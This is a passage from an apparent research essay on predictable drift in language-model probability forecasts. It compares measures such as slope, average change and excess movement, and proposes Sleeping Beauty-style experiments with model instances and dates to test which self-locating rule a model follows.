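On the forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which is some evidence that drift and inaccuracy go together. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 on yes-or-no questions like these scores 0.25. The set-ups with step-by-step reasoning and almost no drift scored only slightly better than that, while those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse. The relationship might not be causal, since a weak argument could cause both drift and inaccuracy. He and colleagues suggest using their score as a training target but haven't tried it.

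A rough calculation shows how much such training could improve forecasts. If a model's first forecasts are well calibrated and its reasoning then adds a predictable shift, removing the shift improves the expected Brier score by the square of its size. With a slope of 0.037 and a forecast that starts 0.3 above the level at which the fitted line predicts no change, the shift after one step is about 0.011, and removing it would improve the score by only 0.0001. If the shift compounds over ten steps, it reaches about 0.13, and removing it would improve the score by 0.017. That improvement is worthwhile, but most of a poor forecaster's error has other sources.

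Training a model only to reduce drift would also reward it for never updating its forecasts. A model that keeps its first forecast on every question, whatever the evidence, has a slope of zero and no excess movement. Akke and colleagues make a similar point about their own tasks, where an agent could search badly despite having the martingale property, or search well without it. Training directly on accuracy makes more sense when the outcomes are known. Predictable drift can still show that something is wrong when they aren't, but there is little evidence so far that training a model to remove it makes forecasts more accurate.

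### Shifts that the slope can't detect

In the Sleeping Beauty cases, the foreseeable change is the same for everyone who follows a given rule. Under the Halfer Rule, for example, every forecast that two coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A regression slope is a poor way to detect such a shared change, because it measures only how changes differ between high and low forecasts.

Suppose a model's forecasts, some high and some low, all fall by 1/6. The slope is 0 and the intercept is −1/6, so a researcher who looks only at the slope will see nothing wrong. If every forecast starts at 1/2, the researcher can't calculate a slope, since the earlier forecasts don't vary. If the earlier forecasts seem to vary only because of noise in the readings, the formula above gives a slope of −1, which might look like severe overreaction. The average change, which is what matters here, is −1/6 in all three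 cases.

Measuring excess movement can also fail to detect the fall in the probability of a match. When the probabilities of a match and a mismatch go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, movement is (1/6)² + (1/6)², or 1/18. Uncertainty also drops by 1/18, from 1/2 to 4/9, so there is no excess. The return to 1/2 is detectable because the probabilities move by another 1/18 while uncertainty rises by 1/18, giving an excess of 1/9 over the round trip.

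The four studies would therefore differ in what they could detect:

| Study | Main measure | Would it show a fall from 1/2 to 1/3? |
|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Change in the average result | Yes, with its direction |
| He and colleagues | Slope | No; the intercept would help, but they don't report it |
| Akke and colleagues | Corrected slope and excess movement | No, though excess movement would show the return |
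| Kim and colleagues | Distance between earlier and later probabilities | Yes, but not its direction |

Akke and colleagues couldn't have used the average change instead, because the probabilities of all the ligands add up to 1. If one rises, the others must fall by the same total, so the average change is always zero. Testing for a uniform shift requires tracking one chosen claim, such as "the coins match", and keeping the sign of each change.

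### An experiment with instances and dates

None of these studies varies self-locating evidence, for example by telling a model that it is one of several instances and later telling it which one, or by giving it the date between two forecasts. Their findings about drift therefore don't show which of the rules for self-locating evidence, if any, describes a model's answers.

For a direct test, an operator could run the two-coin experiment on two instances of a real model, after giving both the same description of the procedure. A second experiment would separate the thirder from the Lewisian halfer. Here the operator tosses a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads and starts one instance if it lands heads or five if it lands tails. The rules predict these probabilities:

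| | Halfer Rule | Thirder rule | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins match: before the launch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After seeing a coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning the instance number | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin landed heads: before the launch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| While waiting to learn the number | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| After learning "you are instance 1" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

The operator should ask for only one probability in each run, before the launch in some runs, after the coin in others, and after the number in the rest. Otherwise a model might repeat its earlier answer for consistency. The operator also shouldn't branch a conversation to ask several questions, because each branch would be another instance the description didn't mention. It would be best to ask for a bare number at first, because if a model writes out its reasoning, the randomness in its wording gives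 each instance different evidence, as the random bits did for Van Horn's AI.

Two comparisons would help explain an answer of 1/3 in the two-coin experiment. In the first, the operator tells each instance its number *before* showing it a coin, so all three rules give 1/2 throughout. A model that still answers 1/3 is probably making an ordinary mistake about probability. In the second, the operator tells a single instance only that at least one coin landed heads, in reply to a question fixed in advance, so the correct answer is 1/3. A model that answers 1/3 here and 1/2 in the main experiment distinguishes the two kinds of evidence.

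Sleeping Beauty probably appears often in models' training data, so the operator should avoid the familiar story and choose chances and numbers of instances for which no rule gives a well-known answer, as in the second experiment. A model that has only memorised "1/3" will then match none of the rules. A model that has learned a philosopher's argument might still apply it correctly, which would show how it answers such puzzles but not necessarily how it forecasts in ordinary use.

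A version with dates could test that. The operator picks one of two dates at random, 1 March or 1 September, and asks the model how likely some event is by the end of the year, first without giving the date and then after giving it. The operator tells the model how the date is picked, but not whether the event has already happened by then. Each run has only one date, so the three rules agree that the forecast without the date should equal the average of the two forecasts with it. If it doesn't, the model's forecasts are incoherent for a reason unrelated to the dispute between halfers and thirders.

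In every version, the main result would be the average change in one claim's probability from one stage to the next. Noise that averages zero makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 independent runs at each stage would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the change. The fall of 1/6 under the Halfer Rule is nearly six times that standard error.
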